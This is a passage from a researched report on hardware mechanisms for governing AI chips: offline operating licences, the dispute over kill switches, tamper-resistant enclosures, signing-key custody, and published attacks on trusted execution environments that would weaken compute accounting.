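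Petrie also plans for someone breaking the cryptography, perhaps with a quantum computer. Some blocks could use other signature schemes, and some could use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits and share them with the authority. To grant a licence, the block would pick 50 of those bits at random, the authority would reveal them to the holder, and the holder would supply them to the block.

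About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half of the secret. A holder who had kept every licence would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25, which have about 34 million possible combinations. If the block allowed one guess per second, trying them all would take just over a year.

### Slower chips and missing updates

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an unlicensed chip could run at reduced capacity, or lose only one ability, such as fast memory transfers, instead of stopping completely. The Trump administration was drafting a similar rule in early 2026. According to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report, exports of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the maker monitored their use and prevented the buyer from linking them together.

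A chip that can't join a cluster can still run a small model, but it is much less useful for training a large one. If the authority made a mistake, a lawful user would lose less than in a full shutdown, but a smuggler would also lose less because the chip would keep some resale value. A buyer who wanted only a single server might not notice a limit on large clusters.

Withdrawing software support is an even weaker measure. Nvidia could refuse a customer new drivers and technical help, but the chips would keep running on the software they already had, and the customer could probably get newer versions from someone else. The damage would build up slowly, as new AI programs stopped working with old drivers and security flaws went unpatched.

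CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date and, where the rules require one, it has a current operating licence. The maker could then shut a chip down by withdrawing support, because withholding an update would stop the chip from operating.

### What exists already

Secure boot already uses much of this technology. O'Gara and colleagues also point to Intel On Demand, a commercial service that requires customers to buy licences for certain functions of their processors.

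These commercial examples are only weak evidence that licensing would stop a smuggler. Intel can sue a business that cheats, and would lose only the price of some extra features. CNAS acknowledges that makers don't usually design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. It suggests starting with a firmware update for chips about to go to high-risk countries. That would do nothing about chips smugglers already have, because the smugglers have no reason to install the update.

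Foster has a more basic doubt about whether a debug mode can bypass secure boot. He says Nvidia's public documents "sort of go both ways" on this. If it can, a holder could start the chip with firmware that ignores licences. Foster thinks Nvidia could rule this out for exported chips, probably by changing the firmware.

The embedded blocks are further from use. Petrie's paper sets out a design and estimates its size, but reports no prototype. The blocks use standard circuits, so chipmakers could probably build them. But nobody has published a test of whether thousands of them would resist attack as well as Petrie expects.

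### The dispute over backdoors

According to PC Gamer, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in July 2025, after the United States had lifted its restrictions on the H20, to explain whether the chip had a backdoor (a hidden way into a device). CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* adds that the regulator demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor. Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

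American lawmakers were pressing Nvidia at the same time, for nearly the opposite reason. The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered both sides on 5 August, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips* reports. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," he wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

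Reber mainly argues that a built-in way to disable chips is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cites the Clipper chip as a warning and compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He does not object to optional software that the user controls, like the feature that lets people erase a lost phone, but a smuggler would leave such a feature off.

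The post is mainly about switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent. The buyer would know about an operating licence, having to renew it regularly, and CNAS explicitly rules out insecure backdoors. An expiring licence also has no "off" command for a hacker to send. Someone who broke into the authority's computers could block new licences, but chips already running would continue until their allowances ran out.

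The parking brake comparison is harder to answer. A buyer who accepts licensing at purchase can still lose the use of the chips if the authority later refuses to renew the licence. The office that issues the licences also remains a single point of failure.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the dispute. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13 per cent, of its sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). By late 2026, Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had just sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in three months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

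Industry executives warn that mandatory tracking alone would discourage exports, and trade groups say it would give Chinese companies more of the market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. An off-switch would presumably deter more customers than tracking, and the H20 episode suggests that even the suspicion of one can cause trouble.

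CNAS proposes compensating chipmakers with access to markets. If they built in specified security features, the US government could promise to approve more sales to lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to new countries. As with location checks, a Malaysian company might accept a lock if that kept American chips on sale in Malaysia, but it would be much less interested if it could buy a comparable Chinese chip without one.

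### When a lawful user loses permission

Any system that stops chips automatically will sometimes stop the wrong ones. Nvidia's post lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that use its GPUs. CNAS would apply licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which would spare most such equipment. But hospitals also depend on services that run in data centres.

The connection to the authority could fail, so Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But the blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off. A storm that cut both the electricity and the internet would leave a whole data centre waiting for new licences after the power came back. The owner couldn't store spare licences, because they depend on random numbers that the blocks don't generate until they start.

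Foster's six-month licence and the numbered licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe would both survive a power cut. A thief could use these licences too, so an authority would have to choose between protecting lawful users from outages and limiting how much thieves could use stolen chips. For a hospital, a chip that slowed down instead of stopping might be a reasonable compromise.

A design flaw in the blocks could also stop lawful chips. Petrie expects that makers could manage this risk as they do for other parts of a chip, but an update couldn't repair a flaw in the silicon. Owners of air-gapped data centres may also worry about data theft, because each renewal sends about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of each chip, and well-encrypted stolen data would look the same.

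### Who holds the signing key?

Anyone who stole the authority's secret key could issue unlimited licences. If the authority lost every copy of the key, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Keeping backups in several places protects against loss, but each backup gives thieves another target.

Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that can sign messages without releasing the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit how many chips a stolen key could unlock. This matters because the matching public key is part of each chip's circuitry, so the authority couldn't switch the affected chips to a new key, and the thief could unlock them for as long as they lasted.

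The key would also be in constant use. For one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That requires 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, so the key couldn't be kept in a vault. One signature might be able to cover many blocks, but each block would then probably need extra circuitry to check it.

Foster would divide the key among six countries that control essential steps in chip production, and let any four of them issue a licence. In the standard method for doing this, the key is the height at which a cubic curve crosses the vertical axis, and each country gets one other point on the curve. Four points determine the curve, but with only three it could cross the axis anywhere, so three countries together would know nothing about the key.

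Reassembling the key would briefly expose all of it on one machine. Petrie mentions multisignature systems, in which each party has its own key and a licence is valid only with enough signatures.

If each licence needed signatures from any four of six countries, a thief would have to steal four keys, and the system could survive the loss of two. But any three countries could block every licence by refusing to sign. If only two signatures were needed, five countries would have to refuse to block a licence, but a thief would need only two keys.

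Foster's reasons are mainly political. He says that scientists he knows in Europe and Asia deeply mistrust the American government, and that other countries won't accept a US president deciding alone who may run AI chips. Sharing the key would also protect the system if one member became untrustworthy or, like Taiwan, faced the risk of invasion. Countries that only buy chips would still have no vote, so a Malaysian company, for example, would depend on six governments instead of one.

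O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators this much power could hinder legitimate business and restrict personal freedom. Some proposals already use licensing for much more than disabling stolen chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide pause on training AI models above a certain size. Petrie suggests that future licences could allow only approved models or types of work. Foster hopes that governments will eventually use AI safety conferences to negotiate the conditions for getting a licence.

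A foreign buyer therefore has good reason to ask what else the authority might demand later. Splitting the key stops one government from changing the conditions alone, but doesn't limit what four governments could agree to. A treaty or sales contract could list the permitted reasons for refusing a licence, though the buyer would need some way to enforce it.

### Foster's licensing bill

Foster wanted licensing from the start. Reuters reported in May 2025 that his planned bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for keeping unlicensed ones from starting, and that the second would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act, as introduced later that month, provided only for a study of licensing and included the clause against mandatory kill switches.

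In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year. Infobae reports that the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, the chip would need an active licence to run at all. If a chip checked its licence only when it went online, a smuggler could keep using it offline. In his 2025 talk, Foster described a check that happens whenever the chip starts, so ynet's version is probably closer to what he intends.

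Foster's bill should have a better chance because his party, the Democrats, won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. But the White House's alliance with Nvidia helped stall earlier export restrictions, and this bill would require a feature that Nvidia has said its chips will never have.

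## How are chips protected against physical tampering?

Usage licences, FLOP counters and location checks all depend on circuits and keys inside a machine held by somebody else, who can open it in a workshop and spend months tampering with it. Banks and governments have dealt with a similar problem for decades because they also have to keep secret keys in equipment that strangers can reach.

### Vaults, alarms and seals

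Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey written at IBM in 2000, describes the main approaches. It compares tamper-resistant hardware to a bank vault, because steel, ceramic or hard resin makes getting in slow and difficult. The owner may never find out about a break-in if the attacker hides the damage. The survey compares tamper-responding hardware to a burglar alarm, because sensors detect a break-in and trigger a reaction, usually erasing secret keys. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a visible trace of a break-in, such as a torn seal, but doesn't stop the attacker or react, so it is useful only if somebody inspects it.

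No serious proposal for AI chips assumes a tamper-proof device, meaning one that nobody could open however much they spent. Weingart lists lasers, acid sprays, water jets and careful cutting by hand with a knife among the ways to get through a protective coating. Thieves avoided having to break through the thick steel of cash machines on site by towing them away.

The main goal of physical protection is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, according to NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the US government standard for devices that hold secret keys. For AI chips, the cost per chip matters most, because someone with 10,000 smuggled chips has to pay it 10,000 times unless breaking the first one reveals a shortcut for the rest. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say the cost per device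 is hard to estimate.

Several layers of protection are harder to defeat than one. The nShield Edge, a small commercial security module, has hard epoxy over its electronics and a seal on its outer case. Entrust's *Physical Security* notes that the epoxy would also show damage, but nobody can inspect it behind the seal. If an attack takes several days, an outer seal can also expose it before the attacker reaches the inner layers, as long as someone checks the seal in that time.

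### What banks and governments use

Banks keep their cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, the hardened signing devices that Petrie recommends for a licensing authority. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) traces the technology to military cipher machines and to the modules that encrypt the PINs customers enter at cash machines.

Maintenance was an early weakness. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes a Visa security module whose service engineer could disable the tamper sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks tolerated this because they watched the modules in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. The engineer came to replace the battery, so makers later fixed the problem by moving it to the outside of the device. Anderson says that breaking through the sensing layer now makes the module useless.

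Anderson and Kuhn consider the critical question to be whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. A bank can usually prevent this because it owns its security module and wants to protect the secrets inside it. The holder of a smuggled chip is the opponent and has unlimited unsupervised time with it.

The current version of the US standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The table gives their physical requirements, as summarised in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) and atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019).

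| Level | What the device needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and an opaque cover |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, individually numbered seals, and covers and doors that detect opening and erase the keys; protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and against deliberately induced faults |

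At Level 3, an attacker might avoid the doors and drill through the back. Level 4 is meant to prevent this by putting sensors on every side. The levels cover settings ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location, which is where a smuggled chip would be. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices were rated Level 4, all sold by IBM or Private Machines.

Even Level 4 doesn't guarantee security. NIST states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The standard is for unclassified information, and its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. It doesn't list foreign intelligence services, which could well get hold of a chip exported to the wrong place.

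### The parts of a secure enclosure

Weingart describes an IBM design that passed the highest level of an earlier version of the standard. A thin polyester sheet surrounds the circuit board. A pattern of fine conductive lines, called a mesh, runs across the sheet, and a circuit monitors the lines' electrical resistance. Cutting a line or pressing two together changes the resistance and sets off the alarm. The mesh protects against probes, which are fine needles for reading or altering the signals on a board.

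Hard resin covers the sheet, and a metal case encloses everything. The lines and the resin are chemically similar, so a solvent strong enough to remove the resin would probably damage the lines too. Cutting is also risky, because the sheet lies unevenly under the resin and the attacker can't easily tell when to stop.

Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. A voltage sensor guards against glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply to make the processor make an error. Without this protection, a well-timed glitch during secure boot can make the chip accept firmware that its maker never signed.

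The temperature sensor detects cooling that could stop the keys from being erased. The keys are stored in memory that normally loses its contents without power, but when cold it can keep them for seconds to hours, which may be long enough for an attacker to read them. X-rays can also burn the contents into the memory, so that cutting the power no longer erases them. Radiation sensors are meant to detect the X-rays, and light sensors can detect both an opened case and the lasers that attackers use to read or change memory.

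When a sensor trips, the IBM device cuts power to the key memory and connects the memory's power pin to ground, which drains it quickly. Overwriting the keys would take longer and need power that the attacker may already have cut. Weingart would have the device erase the keys if the temperature leaves the safe range, but only stop if the voltage falls because someone has switched the machine off.

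All of this needs a battery while the machine is off. An alternative is a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. Chips often use differences between memory cells. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the electrical properties of the mesh itself. Damaging the mesh would then change the readings, and the device could no longer derive its key.

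A PUF has two drawbacks. Deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can react in about a millisecond. The key also passes through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and an attacker with fine enough probes might read it there. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to ensure that an attacker can't reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

Seals need no electronics. A good seal has a random pattern that even its maker cannot reproduce. One old method heats an aluminium case and cools it suddenly, covering the surface with fine cracks as individual as a fingerprint. The verifier photographs the case before shipping it, and an inspector later compares the surface with the photograph. Printed seals are weaker, and Weingart reports that counterfeiters had already copied holographic ones.

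GCSB's *Tamper Evident Seals* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, requires agencies to record the seals on Top Secret systems in a secured register, so that nobody can replace one unnoticed. For exported chips, the verifier would have to keep the register, because an operator who controlled it could replace a broken seal and update the entry. A seal should also tear when someone tries to move it, unlike the serial-number stickers in the New York case.

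### Heat and cables

IBM could wrap its small board in plastic and resin because the board produced little heat. An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and would overheat if wrapped the same way. FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne's proposal, therefore needs a secure enclosure that keeps tools out while still letting heat escape.

The barrier could go between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Alternatively, the enclosure could surround the cooler as well, but an air-cooled machine would then need holes in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe.

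Liquid cooling may be easier to enclose. The pipes could pass through the wall, perhaps with a similar protective filling, or the liquid could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit at the wall. Both are untested sketches, and the second would need a heat exchanger, which would take up space and make the coolant somewhat warmer.

The foam would also serve as a sensor. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system in which a transmitter fills an enclosure with radio waves and a receiver measures how they arrive, producing a "fingerprint" of everything inside. If someone inserts a tool or moves a part, the fingerprint changes and the system raises an alarm. The method is attractive for a large box full of pipes and cables because it doesn't require wrapping each board in a mesh.

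Petrie and Aarne point out that tests of that prototype used only metal probes. The original proposal also assumed that an attacker could not predict how tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) questions this assumption, because an attacker might send signals that imitate the expected fingerprint. It therefore studies enclosures with surfaces that can change how they reflect radio waves. A fingerprint that keeps changing should be harder to imitate, though fans and flowing coolant may also disturb the fingerprint.

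The cables are another problem, because an AI chip constantly exchanges data with other chips, while a bank's module mostly exchanges short messages. Every cable needs an opening in the wall, and flexHEG's interlock would have to encrypt everything that leaves.

### Shipping, repairs and large numbers

A new chip may spend weeks in transit or storage without power. If the signing key is in battery-backed memory, a flat battery erases it, so a thief gains nothing by waiting. But if a delivery is stuck in customs for too long, a lawful buyer could receive chips that can't sign anything.

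A mechanism that destroys the chip needs power to work, so a thief could wait for the battery to run out and then open the enclosure without destroying the chip. Designers could address this by making the chip also depend on a key that disappears when the power runs out. The buyer would then need a safe way to get a replacement key after a long delay.

Transport conditions could also set off the sensors. Memory starts to hold its contents without power at just below freezing, and a shipment could easily get that cold in a lorry in winter. A temperature threshold strict enough to stop an attacker from freezing the memory might also cause a device to erase its keys during a lawful shipment. Weingart warns designers to allow for the temperatures a device may be exposed to in transit.

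Repairs become more of a problem as the enclosure gets bigger. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a GPU replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a single GPU has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting five years without replacement, but the chance that all 72 in a rack will do so is only about 20 per cent. Fans, pumps and power supplies also fail.

Faults that interrupt work without necessarily requiring a new part are much more frequent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is about one interruption for every 50,000 hours of GPU time, or one a month for a rack of 72 GPUs. If even a few of these required a technician to open the rack, a permanently sealed enclosure would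 be impractical.

Petrie and Aarne propose building in spare accelerators so that a sealed rack can tolerate a few failures. This suits the NVL72, in which the GPUs communicate through central switches. It is less suited to Google's AI chips, which pass data to their neighbours in a grid, where one dead chip can disrupt the routes of others. An operator could also open the enclosure while an inspector watches and then fits a new seal. This would be manageable once every few years, but hardly once a month.

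Even a small error rate would also produce many false alarms across millions of chips. If one enclosure in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 separately enclosed GPUs would have 100 a year. If the alarm only erased a key, the maker could perhaps inspect the chip and issue a new key. If the alarm destroyed the chip, somebody would have to pay for the lost hardware.

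Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers might accept a data centre costing 1 to 2 per cent more in normal circumstances, 5 per cent more if regulation required it, and 20 per cent more if the project had high-level backing. These figures cover the whole flexHEG system, including the guarantee processor, so only part of the extra money could be spent on the enclosure.

### Around the chip, the server or the rack

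Most of these problems depend on where designers draw the boundary.

| | Inside the chip package | Around a board or server | Around a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could add it | The chipmaker, in a new design | The chipmaker or another company | Another company, using standard rack sizes |
| When protection begins | During manufacture | After assembly of the board or server | After assembly of the rack |
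| Heat | Has to cross a very thin barrier | Air or liquid has to cross the wall | Air or liquid has to cross the wall |
| Data to encrypt at the boundary | NVLink and network traffic | Network traffic, and NVLink if the wall surrounds a single GPU | Mainly network traffic |
| Repairs | Replace the chip | Replace the unit, or reseal it | Spare GPUs, or supervised opening |
| GPUs exposed by one breach | 1 | Typically 1 to 8 | 72 in an NVL72 |

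Protection inside the chip package is the strongest in several respects. It would cover the chip in transit, and an attacker would probably need equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits too small to see with an ordinary microscope, to defeat it. But only the chipmaker could add it, and it couldn't be added to existing chips.

A rack enclosure would be quicker to develop because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But it would protect the GPUs only once they were installed in the rack, so a broker could divert them before then. It also has more surface where an attacker could find a flaw. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour several layers. A larger enclosure could keep an attacker from getting delicate tools near the chip, and protection inside the package would still work if the outer wall failed.

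At least one company, TamperSec, is working on the problem. Cankaya and colleagues mention "tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators" and cite TamperSec's website, where Happel describes the idea. In a hiring notice, jonathan h writes that TamperSec's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips and uses sensor layers with conductive traces, which suggests some form of mesh. These are the company's own claims, not independent test results, and "tamper-proof" is a stronger term than makers of bank modules generally use.

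The protected boundary could also be the whole building. Cankaya and colleagues propose leaving the chips unprotected and placing a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The devices would record a fingerprint of all the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work explained that traffic. This would avoid the heat problem and let technicians repair the machines as usual.

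However, the scheme works only if no other connection leaves the building. The operator owns the site and could hide a radio transmitter or send signals through the power lines. The paper leaves the physical monitoring needed to prevent this to others. The scheme is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, so it would not directly detect a computation whose results stayed inside. It also would not cover a smuggled chip in an unknown building.

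### Erasing keys and destroying chips

A chip that has lost its signing key can still multiply matrices. If the goal is to stop the holder from using it, the response has to disable the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne consider three ways of doing this permanently:

- **Excess voltage.** Capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into the chip when a sensor trips. Makers could add them to existing boards without changing the chip.
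- **Antifuses.** The chip contains thousands or millions of these one-way connections, and works only if they are in the right state. Tampering sets them all permanently. This needs a new chip design.
- **Nanothermite.** A small electrical pulse ignites a thin layer of reactive material, and the heat destroys part of the chip. The authors call this the more experimental option.

A gentler option would be to encrypt the chip's firmware with a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF). If tampering destroyed the key, the chip couldn't start. But an attacker would need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to run every chip of that type, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

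A cruder method is to destroy the chip with explosives. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, reports tests of small commercial explosives on Nvidia P100s, an older data-centre GPU. The speaker calls the method reliable and ready for immediate deployment, but three of the eight arrangements tested left the chip intact or had no clear effect, and another only knocked it loose. Some of the others pulverised it.

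The experiments show that a small charge can destroy a GPU if it is in the right place. They did not include a tamper sensor, which is probably the harder part. According to the talk, such a product would also need containment, permits and approval for transport. Airlines and data centre insurers are unlikely to accept thousands of these devices, and foreign buyers who object to a software kill switch are unlikely to accept one that uses explosives.

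### When a seal is enough

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how chips have been used, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of them unnoticed. An operator with a licence and a reputation could lose both if an inspector finds broken seals. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras, and most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne say that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but that doing so unnoticed on a large share of the machines in a busy data centre would be much harder.

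How much a seal can show depends on how often inspectors visit. If an inspector comes once a year and finds a broken seal, the operator may have tampered with the meter at any time since the last visit, so the whole year's signed totals are in doubt. Cameras could narrow down when the seal was broken. Inspectors also find the evidence too late to prevent a violation, so seals suit rules for which a later penalty is enough.

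At a site inspectors cannot visit, a smuggler can remove the seal without anyone noticing. For compute accounting there, it would be enough for the chip to erase its signing key when it detects tampering, because it could then no longer sign false reports. The verifier would receive no reports at all. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send a signed "all OK" message, and that the verifier investigate any accelerator whose messages stop. This helps when the chip is at a known address, but much less when it has already disappeared.

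An operating licence needs more protection than a report does. Erasing a key doesn't stop a thief who has bypassed the licence check, and Petrie's security blocks have no secret key to erase. Enforcing a licence on a smuggled chip requires either an enclosure that disables the chip before the thief can reach the circuits that check the licence, or circuits that can withstand the attack.

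## How well do the protections hold against determined attackers?

Compute accounting depends on six assumptions. For each, the table shows what goes wrong if it is false and how many chips that would affect. The number of chips often matters most, because one person who finds a flaw in a shared design can tell everyone else how to exploit it.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | Chips affected |
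|---|---|---|
| The device key stays secret | The holder can sign false totals and answer location checks from another place | One, unless a shared flaw exposes every key |
| Only approved firmware runs | The meter can undercount, and the chip can ignore its licence | Usually every chip of that model |
| The counter sees all the work | The signature is genuine but the total is too low | Every chip of that model |
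| No chip leaves the factory compromised | A hidden change can defeat the key, the meter or the lock | A batch, or every chip of that model |
| The licensing key is safe | A thief can unlock chips at will | Every chip that accepts the key |
| The verifier is honest | It can overlook violations, invent them or leak what it learns | Every chip it oversees |

Researchers have attacked device keys and firmware checks on commercial hardware, so there are test results for both. The evidence on the other assumptions is mostly past cases and expert opinion.

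### Can the holder extract the key?

No one seems to have publicly reported extracting the signing key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The closest test results are for server CPUs, whose trusted execution environments rely on similar keys. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these environments.

WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) used physical access and at most about $1,000 of equipment to recover an attestation key from Intel's SGX, an older technology that isolates single programs. Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) also used physical access, and broke both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with a $50 device. The costs come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and SecurityWeek.

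The TEE.fail attack matters more for AI chips because it targets Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the CPU protections that Nvidia's confidential computing needs on the host server. According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline of flaws in such protections, the attack extracted attestation keys from both, using physical access, control of the operating system and about $1,000 of equipment.

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two earlier attacks worked on its third-generation Xeon processors, and the TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to the newer fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, and said software could reduce the risk, but probably at a high cost.

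TEE.fail undermines any compute accounting scheme that runs its metering program in a protected virtual machine on the CPU. A chip holder with the CPU's key could sign any total as if the program had reported it. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation", because Nvidia's confidential computing uses the CPU's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor.

TEE.fail did not target the GPU's own key, which a verifier relies on when it queries the GPU directly, as Fleet Intelligence does. The GPU's main memory is also harder to reach than a server's memory modules because it sits inside the chip package. A meter inside the GPU might therefore withstand an attack that would defeat one on the CPU, but nobody has published a comparable test on a GPU.

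A stolen key belongs to one processor, but if the verifier checks only that a genuine Intel processor signed the report, an attacker could use that key to sign reports for every server in a building. O'Gara and colleagues would register each chip's public key and check its reports against an ownership record, so someone who wanted to falsify 10,000 chips' totals would need 10,000 keys. The researchers would also have each chip generate its own key, because a factory that creates keys elsewhere and copies them in has to be sure that it deleted every other copy.

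TDXRay, a later attack by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, doesn't need physical access. It lets a malicious cloud host infer sensitive data from virtual machines that TDX protects. According to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replied that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing software for these machines. A carefully written metering program could presumably follow that guidance, and the work it reports is less secret than a customer's data.

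### Whom do the makers defend against?

Neither AMD nor Intel treated TEE.fail as a fault in its product. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because SEV-SNP is not supposed to resist physical attacks. Intel said that it still considered such attacks out of scope as well.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that the purpose of these environments is to resist someone with physical access.

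The makers' position makes more sense for an ordinary cloud customer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, notes that the same company usually owns the servers and runs the hypervisor. The design protects customers from the software that company runs, but relies on the company to look after the hardware. A hospital renting servers from a large cloud company can reasonably rely on it too, since the company guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the machines. With an exported chip, however, the company that looks after the hardware is the one under suspicion.

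Nvidia's protections have a similar limit. Ansari quotes a report by the American research organisation RAND, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". O'Gara and colleagues say that the physical security of today's trusted execution environments was not designed for untrusted operators or for places that inspectors never visit.

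Research that builds on these products often makes the same exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes using TDX and the H100 to prove properties of large AI models. Its threat model includes an operator who controls the host machine but excludes physical attacks on the hardware, including swapping one GPU for another. A regulator therefore couldn't adopt such a scheme unchanged for chips in an unfriendly company's building.

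Chipmakers can still respond to some physical attacks when they choose to. In late 2024, an attack called BadRAM broke AMD's protections with about $10 of equipment. AMD's current firmware checks for this kind of interference when the machine starts, and the attestation shows that the check has finished. AMD has not extended its protections to cover TEE.fail.

### Does only approved firmware run?

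A mistake in the code that checks firmware is more dangerous than one stolen key, because the mistake is usually present in every chip of the same design. In February 2025, Google reported such a mistake in AMD's CPUs, which used a weak method to check who had signed their microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. As a result, an attacker with control of the host could load malicious microcode, even on a machine protected by SEV-SNP.

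AMD released updates to address the flaw. This works well for operators who want to be secure, but an operator trying to hide work from a meter would rather keep the flaw. The verifier would have to reject reports from chips without the update and make sure that an operator could not pass off an unpatched chip as an updated one.

Outsiders can say less about Nvidia's firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how researchers pieced the design together from scattered, incomplete information. The only open-source part was the GPU kernel module, a component of the driver. The researchers offered informed guesses about the parts they could not test. They still found security weaknesses, which they reported to Nvidia. A treaty body relying on the same chips would presumably want better access.

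Some of the software that links GPUs together is also outside the signed evidence. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) studied the B300, a Blackwell model whose operator can divide linked GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Customers can verify the CPU's protection and the GPUs' confidential mode, but they cannot yet get a signed statement about the program that manages the NVLink switches, its settings, or the routes it has set up between GPUs. An accounting scheme that tracks which chips are working together would have to rely on the operator's unverified reports for part of that information.

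### Does the counter see all the work?

Compute accounting would need both confidential mode and performance counters, but Nvidia's Hopper chips currently can't use them together. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a slide deck, states that confidential mode disables all the GPU's performance counters to stop anyone from using them to learn about the data inside. New firmware might keep an internal count that only the meter could read, but the meter would then have to report totals large enough to avoid revealing that data.

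An operator can also keep work out of the total without tampering with a chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could spread a job across several data centres or cloud companies. Ansari gives an example from a RAND analysis. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a developer could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Every meter would count correctly, but no single cloud company would see the whole run.

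Splitting a job used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but that is changing. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents, over ordinary internet connections. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, combined results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can work for the largest models. If they can, verifiers would have to pool their records to detect that several smaller jobs were parts of a single large one.

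Some hardware would have no meter. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. These conversions also show that a commercial operation can physically modify many GPUs, though rebuilding a card is much easier than altering the circuits inside a chip.

### Factories, licensing keys and the verifier

Ansari thinks a state's most serious option is to compromise chips before anyone buys them. Opening and rewiring finished chips takes specialist equipment and must be done one chip at a time, while a hidden change made during design, manufacture or packaging could affect a whole production run. O'Gara and colleagues add that increasing chip complexity makes it harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit, but also harder for the maker to find a malicious one.

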